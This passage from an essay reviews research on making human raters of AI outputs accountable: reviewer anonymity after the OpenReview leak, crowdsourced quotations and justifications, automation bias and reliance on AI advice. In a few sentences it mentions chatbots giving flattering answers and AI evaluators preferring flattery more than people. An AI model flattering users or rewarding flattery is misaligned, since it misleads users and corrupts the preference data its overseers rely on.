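A leak in November 2025 gave anonymous reviewers reason to fear being identified. A bug in OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review, let people look up reviewers' names. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, confirmed that someone had collected and circulated the details of more than 10,000 of its papers (45%). One person posted comments identifying reviewers on 600 papers. The organisers also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

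In a later account of the year's reviewing, ICLR said that threats and attempts at collusion had made reviewers feel pressured to change their scores. It's impossible to tell how many changed them because of the leak. The organisers restored every score to what it had been before the discussion period and gave each paper to a new area chair, the person responsible for recommending a decision. This protected the decisions but removed the scores needed to measure the leak's effect.

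The leak also differed from a policy of signed review. It exposed reviewers who had written frankly, believing that authors would never know who they were. Under a signing policy, reviewers know from the start that they will be named, so they can choose their words accordingly or decline to review.

According to ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), the same bug had very little effect on its own reviewing for language-technology conferences, because reviewers had already finalised nearly all their reports. Exposure can't influence a rating that is already final, although it can still cause trouble for the rater.

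In a survey for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 35% of respondents said they feared being identified if a conference made their reviews public, while about 45% said they did not. Senior researchers were no less worried than junior ones.

Writing can reveal an anonymous reviewer's identity even without a leak. *ECHO* (2026) describes a method for linking an anonymous review to a paper that the same person submitted to the same conference. It compares the expertise and writing style in the two documents, then has a language model re-rank the 20 most likely matches. Raters who only click on A or B give such a method little to analyze, but an employer who asks them to explain every choice in a paragraph may weaken the anonymity it has promised.

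### Students who assess one another

Teachers often have students assess each other's work, and some hide the assessor's name in the hope of franker comments. *Anonymous versus identified peer assessment via a Facebook-based learning application* (Lin, 2018) randomly assigned 32 trainee teachers to comment on videos of their classmates' teaching, either anonymously or under their full names. Anonymous assessors offered more suggestions, including vague ones and specific ideas for extending a lesson. Named assessors expressed more support and opposition, and wrote more reflective comments. The anonymous group thought they had learned more, but considered the comments less fair.

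Kobayashi (2020), in *Does anonymity matter?*, compared anonymous, partially anonymous and named assessment among 58 trainee teachers at an American university. The trainees preferred anonymity, but Kobayashi concluded that they may not need it to engage with the task.

These studies are small, and their measures are poor indicators of accuracy. Kobayashi judged the quality of feedback by counting words and negative statements, and Lin classified comments by type. A student could write a long, critical comment about a good lesson. A test of accuracy would have compared named and anonymous students' marks with an experienced teacher's. Until someone makes that comparison for AI outputs, raters' preference for anonymity is a reason to consider it for their comfort, but not evidence that it improves their labels.

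### What raters of AI outputs have to fear

The usual argument for anonymous review is that it protects reviewers from retaliation. A reviewer who criticises a paper by name may later need its author's support for a job or a grant, and students who review each other's work still have to share a classroom. A rater who calls an AI system's answer false doesn't risk retaliation from the system, so one of the main arguments for anonymity doesn't apply.

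The format of preference labels weakens the argument further. A reviewer afraid of giving offence can recommend every paper for publication, but a rater comparing two answers has to choose one, and equal leniency towards both doesn't change the choice. If the rater would have given answer A 3 points and answer B 4, adding a point to each still leaves B ahead. Leniency would do more damage where raters score a single answer, or where they know that one answer comes from their employer's model.

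An employer can withhold work from a rater whose labels it dislikes, which gives a named rater a reason to conform. The threat of losing work isn't necessary, though, since the students who graded their own essays changed their grades for a reader who had no power over them. Fellow raters can also apply pressure, particularly if one of them is senior and the group has to agree on a label.

The review trials offer little guidance on anonymity towards an employer, because the journal knew the reviewers' names in every condition. They tested the effect of adding an audience besides the editor, such as the authors, a colleague or the public. That may help explain why naming had so little effect on the quality of reviews, while it had a clear effect on students who would otherwise have been anonymous to everyone. Paid raters usually resemble the reviewers, since the platform can connect each label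 to an account. An employer that already traces labels this way has less to gain from naming raters.

Publishing raters' names would also bring back the risk of retaliation by outsiders, which does not depend on the AI system. Some of the people who harassed ICLR's reviewers had no paper under review. Outsiders may care just as much about how a chatbot answers questions on abortion or a disputed border, and could retaliate against the people whose ratings helped shape those answers.

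## Experiments that ask labellers to give reasons

An employer can ask raters for reasons without revealing their names. Researchers have tested this on online labour platforms, mainly Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn a few cents for each short task. Most workers in these experiments were labellers, who sorted web pages or sentences into categories. They resemble raters of AI outputs more than students or peer reviewers do, because they judge one text after another for an employer they never meet. The results range from a large improvement to none, and seem to depend largely on the kind of reason the employer asks for.

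### Quoting the evidence

The most favourable result comes from an experiment on search results that McDonnell, Lease and colleagues first reported in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) and that Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues analysed at greater length in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020). Workers read what somebody was looking for, such as information on adopting a dog, then rated the relevance of a web page on a four-point scale. In one version of the task they gave only the rating, and in another they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers paid five cents for either version and collected five ratings per page for each.

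Expert assessors at TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines, had already judged all 700 pages. In the table, accuracy is the share of pages on which workers agreed with the experts about relevance. Someone who called every page relevant would have scored 54%. Agreement between workers is on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy, smallest team | Accuracy, five people | Agreement |
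|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% (one worker) | 84% | 0.61 |
| Rating and quotation | 80% (one worker) | 92% | 0.79 |
| Rating and quotation, then review | 85% (one worker, one reviewer) | 96% | 0.85 |

The researchers ignored the quotations when they calculated the results in the second row, so the improvement did not come from throwing out badly supported ratings.

The third row adds reviewers, who saw the first worker's rating and quotation, confirmed or changed the rating, and explained why in their own words. One worker and one reviewer together did about as well as five workers who gave no reasons. A quotation can make a mistake obvious. One worker rated a page definitely not relevant to adopting a dog but quoted a passage about dogs that needed new homes, so the reviewer corrected the rating. Four reviewers voting together corrected 82% of the first workers' mistakes and introduced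 no new ones.

Kutlu and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.79, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If individual workers are right on 80% of pages and the majority of five is right on 92%, the score can't be much higher than 0.64, however the errors are distributed, unless the method of breaking ties made a large difference. The accuracy figures look sounder. When the researchers reanalysed the 43% of their data that hadn't been lost, they found that individual workers were right about 63% of the time without quotations and 78% with them.

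### Why quoting might help

Accountability is one possible explanation, since a quotation is easy to check and workers may have worried more about being caught guessing. But finding a supporting passage also requires reading at least part of the page, even if nobody will look at the quotation. Careless workers may also have avoided the task that looked like more work.

Kutlu and colleagues could rule out some other explanations for the gain. It remained when they reduced the four-point scale to relevant or not relevant, so workers had not merely become better at choosing between neighbouring grades. The quotation task also did not attract noticeably more experienced workers, at least in the 43% of data that survived. Experienced and inexperienced workers were both more accurate when they had to quote.

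The design can't separate the effect of accountability from that of forced reading, since every worker who had to find a passage also had to submit it. It also can't rule out that careless workers left, which Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge as a possible effect of paying the same for both tasks. Suppose careful workers are right 80% of the time and careless ones 50%. If half of the ratings without quotations came from careless workers, average accuracy would be 65%. It would rise to 80% if all the careless workers left, even if nobody judged pages more carefully.

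The time workers took suggests, though not conclusively, that giving a quotation involved little extra reading. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks eventually averaged 29 seconds per page with a quotation and 27 seconds without, and the extra two seconds had to include copying the passage. But these workers were only 8% of the total, and they took longer over their first few quotations. The 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues that introduced the method asked people to mark several important words or phrases in each film review, and giving these reasons doubled the time they took.

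How an employer should use quoting depends on why it works. If it drives careless people away, a vendor with a fixed staff will gain little from it, and an open platform could get the same benefit by testing workers before hiring them. If it makes people read, the employer doesn't need to threaten a review. Raters' belief that somebody will check matters only if quoting works through accountability.

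### A larger study with weaker results

The same group collected about 25,000 more ratings, all with quotations, for *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018). The majority of five workers agreed with the experts on 80% of pages, compared with 92% before, so asking for quotations doesn't guarantee 92% agreement. The study doesn't show whether quotations had stopped helping, because it used different search topics and a different way of choosing pages, and had no group that rated without quoting.

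Changing the order of the tasks affected the accuracy of majority votes more than quotations had. The majority was right on 67.3% of 370 pages when the pages came in random order, so that workers jumped between search topics, and on 78.1% when workers finished one topic before starting another. The researchers suggest that staying on a topic helped workers settle on a consistent standard for relevance. Raters of AI outputs might similarly benefit from judging several medical questions in a row, which would require no extra work.

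The two studies also got opposite results when they used the quotations to filter ratings. In the first, discarding ratings whose quotations overlapped little with other workers' quotations for the same page raised accuracy from 92% to 96%. In the second, the same filter lowered it from 80% to 78%. If most raters quoted the same reassuring sentence in a chatbot's answer, this filter would discard the ratings of the few who quoted the error.

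Quotations proved more useful for investigating disagreements. Two of the researchers examined 200 pages on which most workers had disagreed with the experts. They sided with the experts on 51.5% of these pages and attributed 21.5% of the disagreements to expert mistakes and 20% to differences of opinion. If these disagreements were typical of the rest, the experts had made a clear mistake on about 4% of all pages, and the study's accuracy figure counted the workers' correct answers on those pages as errors. An employer who collects reasons could find faulty gold questions the same way, and would have some basis for settling a rater's appeal.

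### What a quotation can't show

A passage about dog adoption can show that a page is relevant, but no single passage can show that a page is irrelevant, because the useful part may be elsewhere. Workers noticed this problem, and some who had rated a page irrelevant entered "N/A" as their quotation, while others used a stock phrase that the researchers had provided for pages that were mostly pictures.

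Raters of AI outputs would have the same trouble with omissions. A rater can quote the false claim in answer A that antibiotics will bring relief within three days, but has no sentence to quote as evidence when a flattering answer says nothing false but fails to mention that the user is mistaken.

A more serious difference is that a web page contains the evidence of its relevance, whereas neither of the chatbot's answers contains the evidence about antibiotics. A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds can quote the promise in answer A as a reason to prefer it. Having to quote would make that rater read A more closely but wouldn't expose the mistake. A quotation from an outside medical source would be a better test, but none of these experiments required one. I therefore expect quoting to help most with faults that are visible in the text, such as a contradiction or an ignored instruction,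 and least with persuasive falsehoods.

### Explanations in people's own words

Free explanations are more flexible than quotations, but harder to check. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned workers to four versions of a writing task. All the workers read passages and wrote multiple-choice questions about them that were meant to be hard for AI systems but answerable by people. One group did only that. Another also explained, in one to three sentences per question, how to reach the right answer and what made the question difficult.

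The other two groups received training, then went through several rounds in which graders scored their questions, sent them feedback and dropped the weakest writers. The graders were experts in one group and mostly fellow workers in the other.

The researchers measured difficulty by how much better people did than an AI model, using only the questions on which human answerers all agreed. The table gives people's lead over one of the two models tested. The last column, calculated from the study's totals, shows how many questions the researchers discarded because human answerers found them unanswerable or disagreed on the answer.

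| Group | Human lead over the model | Questions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 points | 4.2% |
| Writing and explaining | 5.5 points | 6.3% |
| Feedback from workers | 9.7 points | 3.5% |
| Feedback from experts | 13.9 points | 5.1% |

Requiring explanations did not make the questions harder for the model, and the group that wrote them had slightly more questions discarded. This may be because many of the explanations were perfunctory. In a sample of 100, about 48% were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and nearly all of those were trivial remarks that would have fitted any question, such as that it took deep knowledge to answer. The rest were generally much better and discussed the passage in detail. Nobody rewarded good explanations or penalised bad ones, so workers could meet the requirement by pasting the same sentence each time. Nangia and colleagues leave open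 whether explanations would help if the employer removed people who did this.

Expert feedback did help, but it was combined with training and selection. Only a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so the trial can't separate how much those workers improved from how much better they were at the start. Fellow workers could not easily replace the experts. The experts agreed with one another's grades about twice as well as the workers did (0.65 against 0.33 on a scale like the one used for web pages), and the questions written with workers' feedback were easy for the second AI model.

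This was a test of writing, and a person can judge accurately without being able to invent a hard question. But the evidence from judging tasks is also discouraging. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Chang and others in which asking for written justifications did not by itself make workers label images more accurately. Hoffmann and colleagues also found a null result when people had to explain some of their judgments about bugs.

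The quotation task may have done better because workers could not reuse their reasons. Each web page needed its own passage, and a program could check whether the passage came from that page. If that is why, employers should worry less about how much raters write than about whether they could give the same reason for every pair. This is a guess, because nobody in these studies randomly assigned workers to give quotations or free explanations for the same task.

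### Reconsidering after a counterargument

The reasons one labeller writes can also help another. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested a method called justify-and-reconsider. A worker answers a question, writes an argument for that answer, and then reads another worker's argument for the opposite answer. The worker can then keep or change the original answer.

Workers had to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. Some of the rules in the guidelines were unintuitive. For example, holding national office in a country counted as living there, but working there did not. The researchers chose sentences that earlier workers had found difficult.

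Workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time. Those who also justified and reconsidered their answers were right 66% of the time at first and 71% of the time after reading the counterargument. The seven-point difference in first answers appeared even though workers recorded each of those answers before justifying it. After the first question or two, they knew they would have to give a reason, which amounts to pre-decisional accountability for the rest. In another experiment, workers who reconsidered without first writing an argument also reached 71%, so there is no sign that writing one led to defensive bolstering and stopped people from changing their minds. The comparison is loose because that experiment used different workers and fewer sentences.

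Giving reasons may not fully explain these gains. Drapeau and colleagues offered bonuses for good arguments and for a correct answer after reconsidering, so workers who gave reasons also had more to gain from being right. They also could not rule out a selection effect, though similar proportions of both groups dropped out.

A bigger problem is that for every sentence, the correct answer was that the person had lived in the place. A worker who always said yes would have scored 100%, and anything that made workers more willing to say yes would have looked like better judgment. Writing reasons may have improved their judgment by reminding them of the rule about national office, or it may just have made them more willing to say yes. To tell which, the experiment needed some sentences where the correct answer was no.

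Still, the method can correct mistakes that most raters share. Most workers got many of these sentences wrong, so hiring more of them did not help. Simple majority voting stayed at about 58% accuracy, and a statistical method that gave more weight to reliable workers reached only 64%. The full justify-and-reconsider system reached 84% for the same money, because a worker who had found the right answer could persuade others. If most raters believed that antibiotics cure colds, a majority vote would confirm the mistake, but one well-informed rater's explanation might correct it. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* wrongly reports that Drapeau and colleagues found the opposite, that a fixed budget is better spent on extra labels.

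The 84% came from a version that kept only workers who wrote their practice explanations in relatively complex prose. Those workers were better at recognising which arguments should change their minds. In an early version without this selection, almost as many people gave up a correct answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer after reading a good one.

*Cicero*, a later system, replaced the single counterargument with a live discussion between workers. It raised individual accuracy on a similar task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems of this kind. On a word-association task based on the game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. A live discussion lets workers question a weak argument instead of just accepting or rejecting it, but the employer has to get several workers online at once and pay them for the time they spend talking.

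### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

An argument can be persuasive without being right. Drapeau and colleagues compared arguments they had written themselves with arguments written by workers. Readers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading the researchers' arguments and 20% of the time after reading the workers', but the share of changes that led to the correct answer was about the same.

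AI systems can now easily supply such arguments. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against answers to 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. One question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued that a bedroom was likely because it is quiet and private, and also that it was unlikely because people often share one. Human raters then scored how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

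| Arguments shown | Social, right answer | Social, wrong answer | General, right answer | General, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments against right answers had the largest effect, lowering the answers' scores by more than a point on both sets of questions. On the social questions, right answers shown with an argument against them scored slightly lower than wrong answers shown with an argument for them. Someone who chose which arguments raters saw could therefore have made them score wrong answers above right ones, on average.

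Showing raters both sides, with the best case for each answer, did not restore the original scores. It narrowed the gap in scores between right and wrong answers from 1.77 to 0.97 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.46 on the general ones.

Oddly, arguments for correct answers also lowered those answers' scores. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for an obvious answer. The groups may also have differed, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other participants. That weakens every comparison with the first row of the table, but not comparisons between the other rows, whose ratings the researchers collected for the new study.

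*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested arguments separately from quotations. Its 194 judges had 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. They alternated between three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with passages that writers had picked to support each of the two possible answers, and the story with both those passages and the writers' arguments. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so those assigned to a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

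Judges were most accurate when they saw the passages without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the story. The passages helped even though half of them supported wrong answers, probably because they showed judges where to look in the story. Adding the arguments did not help, and a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they had distrusted them. In an early trial, Drapeau and colleagues also found that showing workers arguments on both sides before their first answer did not make them more accurate. An argument may be more useful to people who have already thought about the question and can compare it with their own reasons.

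These findings suggest that when a second rater reviews an AI output, it is better to pass on the first rater's evidence than their advocacy. The second rater can check a quotation from a national health service's advice on colds, but if they see only a confident paragraph in favour of answer A, they have to judge the paragraph itself, which a chatbot may have written.

### Reasons in AI preference data

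Some developers already collect reasons along with preference labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human choices between AI answers, includes a short written justification for each choice. The developers searched these justifications for words associated with particular qualities, counting "accurate", for example, as a reference to correctness. About 49% referred to correctness, about 50% to coherence and 31% to length or wordiness.

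These figures show which reasons raters thought worth mentioning, which may differ from the reasons for their choices. A rater can write that an answer is accurate without having checked it. A rater swayed by flattery may not realise it, and would probably write that answer A was clear and helpful. Raters did openly cite length, which has no bearing on whether an answer is true, much as students used Robert's tennis playing to predict his grades.

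Employers also decide how much raters write. The justifications averaged 215 characters in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, whose guidelines asked for one or two sentences, and 483 in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), whose guidelines set no such limit. The longer justifications mentioned more qualities, but the raters may not have considered more of them before choosing, or made better choices. Neither dataset had a comparison group of raters who gave no reasons, so neither can show whether writing justifications changed any labels.

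Chatbots may also have weakened the case for collecting reasons. In 2016, McDonnell and colleagues reasonably expected their method to work partly because making up a plausible reason for a random choice would take as much effort as doing the task honestly. Today a rater can click on either answer and have a chatbot justify it, and *Arguments that Alter Minds* shows that a chatbot can argue for both. A chatbot can pick out a supporting quotation just as easily. *MicroTalk* selected workers whose explanations used complex prose, a method that would now probably favour people who had a chatbot write for them.

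A rater who chooses honestly and uses a chatbot only to tidy up the wording does little harm to the label. Asking the chatbot which answer is better does more harm, because the label then records a machine's preference, and the three AI evaluators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* preferred flattering answers more often than people did. An employer who sees only a fluent justification can't tell which happened. Raters would find it harder to fake their reasons in a conversation about a few recent choices, but this would cost more.

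Some employers may want to openly offer raters machine assistance, such as suggested passages to quote. Kutlu and colleagues considered this as a way to save effort, but warned that poor suggestions could be worse than none and that even good ones might lead raters to accept weaker evidence than they would have found alone.

No published experiment seems to have randomly made some raters of chatbot answers accountable and compared their accuracy with that of other raters, though AI companies may have run one privately. Published comparisons of rating methods tend to vary something else. *JudgmentBench* (2026), for example, compares two formats for judging AI-written legal work, in which experts either score an output against a list of criteria or choose between two outputs. When the two outputs differed in quality, the experts picked the better one 66.9% of the time. They evidently had room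 to improve, but the study did not vary whether they were accountable for their choices.

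## Experiments on accountable people who check a machine's output

Chatbots are right often enough that a hurried rater can usually accept their answers without making a mistake. People who supervise automated equipment face the same temptation. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for accepting what a machine reports, or assuming all is well when it reports nothing, instead of checking. Some experiments on automation bias also varied whether people were accountable for their performance, so they are a useful comparison for AI rating.

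Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. Suppose the user with a cold mentions a penicillin allergy, and the chatbot recommends penicillin without mentioning the allergy. A rater makes this error if the omission leads them to overlook the allergy too. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine even though better information contradicts it. A rater would make this error by accepting the chatbot's promise of relief within three days while a health service page open in another tab shows that antibiotics don't work on colds.

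### A simulated cockpit

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a simulated flight task that produces both errors. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were.

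Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times when it should have spoken and gave a wrong instruction six times.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall, even though it led to mistakes that people working alone rarely made. Nearly a quarter of the students who had it followed all six wrong instructions. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people look for them, since these students underestimated the aid's accuracy, on average putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

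In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. According to *Check the box!* (2023), a later study of recruitment, this bias fell in their flight simulations when participants had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, credits accountability with reducing errors of both omission and commission.

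This result is better for outcome accountability than the one Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found, probably because of the task. In a cockpit with reliable gauges, anyone who wants to be right knows to look at them. Raters are in a similar position when they have a trustworthy reference and have just got out of the habit of consulting it.

Wilkins notes that in earlier research the experimenter was present and posed as an authority figure, whereas most people who work with automation, including raters who work from home, have nobody supervising them in person. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner, with no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half were told that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a related article, reports that the accountable players shared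 more with their partner and took more time. Accountability can therefore change behaviour even when no authority figure is present, but sharing resources with a machine is a different skill from catching its errors.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Professionals responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had working pilots fly airline-style scenarios in computerised cockpits, with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, however, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance had done better than those who did not.

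The second finding is only a correlation. The researchers could randomly choose which pilots to hold accountable, but they couldn't assign the feeling of being accountable. A conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, without either causing the other. Catching a fault might also make a pilot feel more accountable. And the researchers found the pattern in an analysis they ran after the fact, where some of the many possible comparisons will look impressive by chance.

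The null result may have occurred because pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and their own lives depend on their work, so an experimenter's questions added little. Something similar may have happened in the trials of signed peer review, where the journal knew every reviewer's name anyway. The correlation gives employers more reason to hire raters who already feel responsible for their work than to try to instil that feeling with a warning.

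### Unreliable aids and warnings about responsibility

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, tested a much less reliable machine. Fifty-two undergraduates searched images in a simulated combat task, where mistakes could mean firing on their own side or failing to identify an enemy. They used an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

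That is encouraging because it suggests that accountable people compensated for a bad machine. But the groups were small (13 students each, if the researchers divided them evenly), and the disappearance of a gap is weaker evidence than a fall in errors, because the gap would also close if accountability made people with the better aid slightly worse. Frequent errors from an aid that is wrong four times in ten also remind people to be careful, while a rater who finds nothing wrong with the first 30 answers has no such reminder before the 31st.

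*Check the box!* tested a simpler measure on participants who chose job applicants with the help of a fallible AI dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some were also told that it could make errors, and some were told that they were responsible for the decision. Those warned about errors checked more and rated their own decisions more highly. Those told about their responsibility did not check more, although the researchers had expected them to. Participants who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but this too is a correlation.

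Wilkins points out that being told one is responsible is different from expecting to explain oneself, and the recruitment experiment shows that a reminder of responsibility can have little effect on its own. A line in the rating guidelines saying that each rater's judgment matters may help less than a list of the chatbot's recent mistakes.

### Following a machine because it is easy to defend

In these experiments, checking the machine's output was the best way to prepare for questions. But an accountable person can also answer questions by citing that output. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked participants to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell. Others had to report it on a business loan application, where somebody else would scrutinise it. After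 making a first estimate, participants received advice from either a valuation algorithm or a human estate agent and could revise their figure.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who starts at $300,000, hears $340,000 and settles on $330,000 has moved three-quarters of the way. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, those reporting to a lender relied on the algorithm more than those deciding whether to sell. Learning that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate generally made people rely on it more, but for the algorithm this increase was smaller among those reporting to a lender. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that accountable people focused more on the information that the algorithm was sometimes wrong.

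They had not predicted the first result, so they ran a further experiment in which some participants aimed to be objective and others to be accurate. Those who aimed to be objective preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly. This suggests that people who report to others may choose a machine partly because it looks impartial. Judges may do the same. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites evidence from Albright that an algorithm's recommendation can shield judges from blame for mistakes that become public.

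The house experiment didn't test whether this reliance made people's estimates more accurate, and selling a house differs from applying for a loan in more ways than accountability. For example, a loan applicant might want a higher figure. Still, wanting an excuse would be a bad reason for a rater to rely on a machine. If a developer supplies an automated fact-checker and it finds nothing wrong with answer A, a rater can choose A without reading it and still have an excuse if a reviewer objects.

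### Reviewers who can see how much people use AI

People may also avoid a machine to protect their reputation. The most relevant evidence comes from data annotators, whose work closely resembles AI rating. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 annotators on the freelance platform Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could switch to it. The job paid $10, and 30% of workers would be invited back at double the rate, chosen partly on a human-resources specialist's ratings.

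All the workers knew that an evaluator would see their accuracy. Some also knew that the evaluator would see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases and had a final accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for the others. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing which recommendations to accept. They accepted fewer, and because the AI was often right, they made more mistakes.

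This happened even though Almog had told workers that the evaluator's only task was to judge who would be most accurate with the same AI in another session. Telling workers that the evaluator also knew about their good track records made no difference. When workers chose a trait for the feedback on their public profiles, the share who picked confidence in their own judgment more than doubled if the feedback would also mention their use of AI. They apparently feared looking as if they had no judgment of their own.

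Workers had some reason to worry about being seen to rely on the AI. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, with pay that depended on their eventual partner's accuracy. The raters marked people down for using the AI, and accepting three more of its recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did.

Besides losing work, people fear being judged for how much they use AI. In Almog's companion experiment, 220 people did a similar task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half expected the caller to also compare how much they had used the AI with the average. No money depended on the comparison, and they would probably never meet the caller again, but this half used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the other half and were 2.7 points less accurate.

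When they had to report to someone, Aghazadeh's participants relied more on a machine and Almog's workers relied on it less, probably because the two audiences wanted to know different things. A lender wants a sound figure, and an algorithm is a respectable source for one. An evaluator deciding whom to rehire wants to know what the worker contributes, and a worker who always agrees with the AI seems to contribute nothing. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) makes a similar argument using a mathematical model of managers who care about their careers. Deferring to an AI that disagrees with them may suggest that their expertise is inferior, so they may reject good advice to look competent. Oddly, the model also implies that an AI can be more persuasive if nobody can see how it reached its conclusion. A possible explanation is that a manager can then attribute the disagreement to something the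 AI knew, which is less embarrassing than having misread the same facts.

*Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that people expect more regret when they go against what their colleagues do, and that relying on AI still evokes more regret than relying on human advice.

An employer who monitors whether raters use chatbots can therefore expect them to use chatbots less, but not to rate more accurately. That might be acceptable for preference labels, since the developer is paying for human judgments and can get a chatbot's opinion more cheaply. It would be a bad tradeoff for factual questions, such as those about colds, if the assistant answers them more accurately than the rater does.

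### A partner who shares the screen

A colleague can hold someone accountable without having the power to fire them. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students wrote programs under three arrangements: alone with an AI assistant, with a partner while each had their own assistant, or with a partner and one shared assistant.

Students relied less on AI-generated code when they had a partner, and least when they and their partner shared the assistant. Those who shared it also felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them. Some said they used the AI more responsibly because they knew their partner was watching.

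Being watched is only one of several possible explanations. Students who could ask a partner for ideas may also have needed the AI less, and using less of its code doesn't mean they caught more of its mistakes. *Check the box!* describes earlier flight simulations in which two-person crews were just as prone to automation bias as people flying alone. In those simulations, people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify what the system told them did better than people who only received prompts to verify.

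Pairing raters would roughly double the cost per label, so an employer would want better evidence than this. A shared session could also pressure raters to agree, as Rastogi and colleagues observed when reviewers knew who the professors were.

### Money for being right

Paying people for correct answers also gives them a reason to check, but it differs from accountability because nobody asks them to explain anything. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment in experiments on AI advice. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. For the advice, the researchers chose an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong. Some stronger models they tried were often right,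 so the experiments don't show how good AI advice usually is.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. The next three experiments added money for half of the participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people without money at stake and the second is for people with it.

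| Experiment | AI advice | Correct answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study (812 people) | None | 28% → 33% | 17% → 21% |
| | On request | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Third study (843 people) | None | 28% → 27% | 32% → 41% |
| | On request | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| Fourth study (853 people) | None | 27% → 27% | 35% → 39% |
| | Always shown | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

Money consistently improved accuracy when people could use the AI, but without the AI it helped only in the second study. (One sentence about the fourth study reverses this result, but the study's figures are clear.) Money probably helped more by leading people to ignore bad advice than by making them think harder about the films. When advice was optional, people with money at stake asked for it less often. In the third study, they asked an average of 4.53 times out of six, compared with 5.27 for those without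 money at stake.

The effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know" was smaller and depended on the procedure. When AI was available, money made no reliable difference in the second study, which mentioned the payment rule only at the start and also asked people how confident they were. Money did make a reliable difference in the third and fourth studies, which reminded people of the rule with every question. Even in those studies, people with AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

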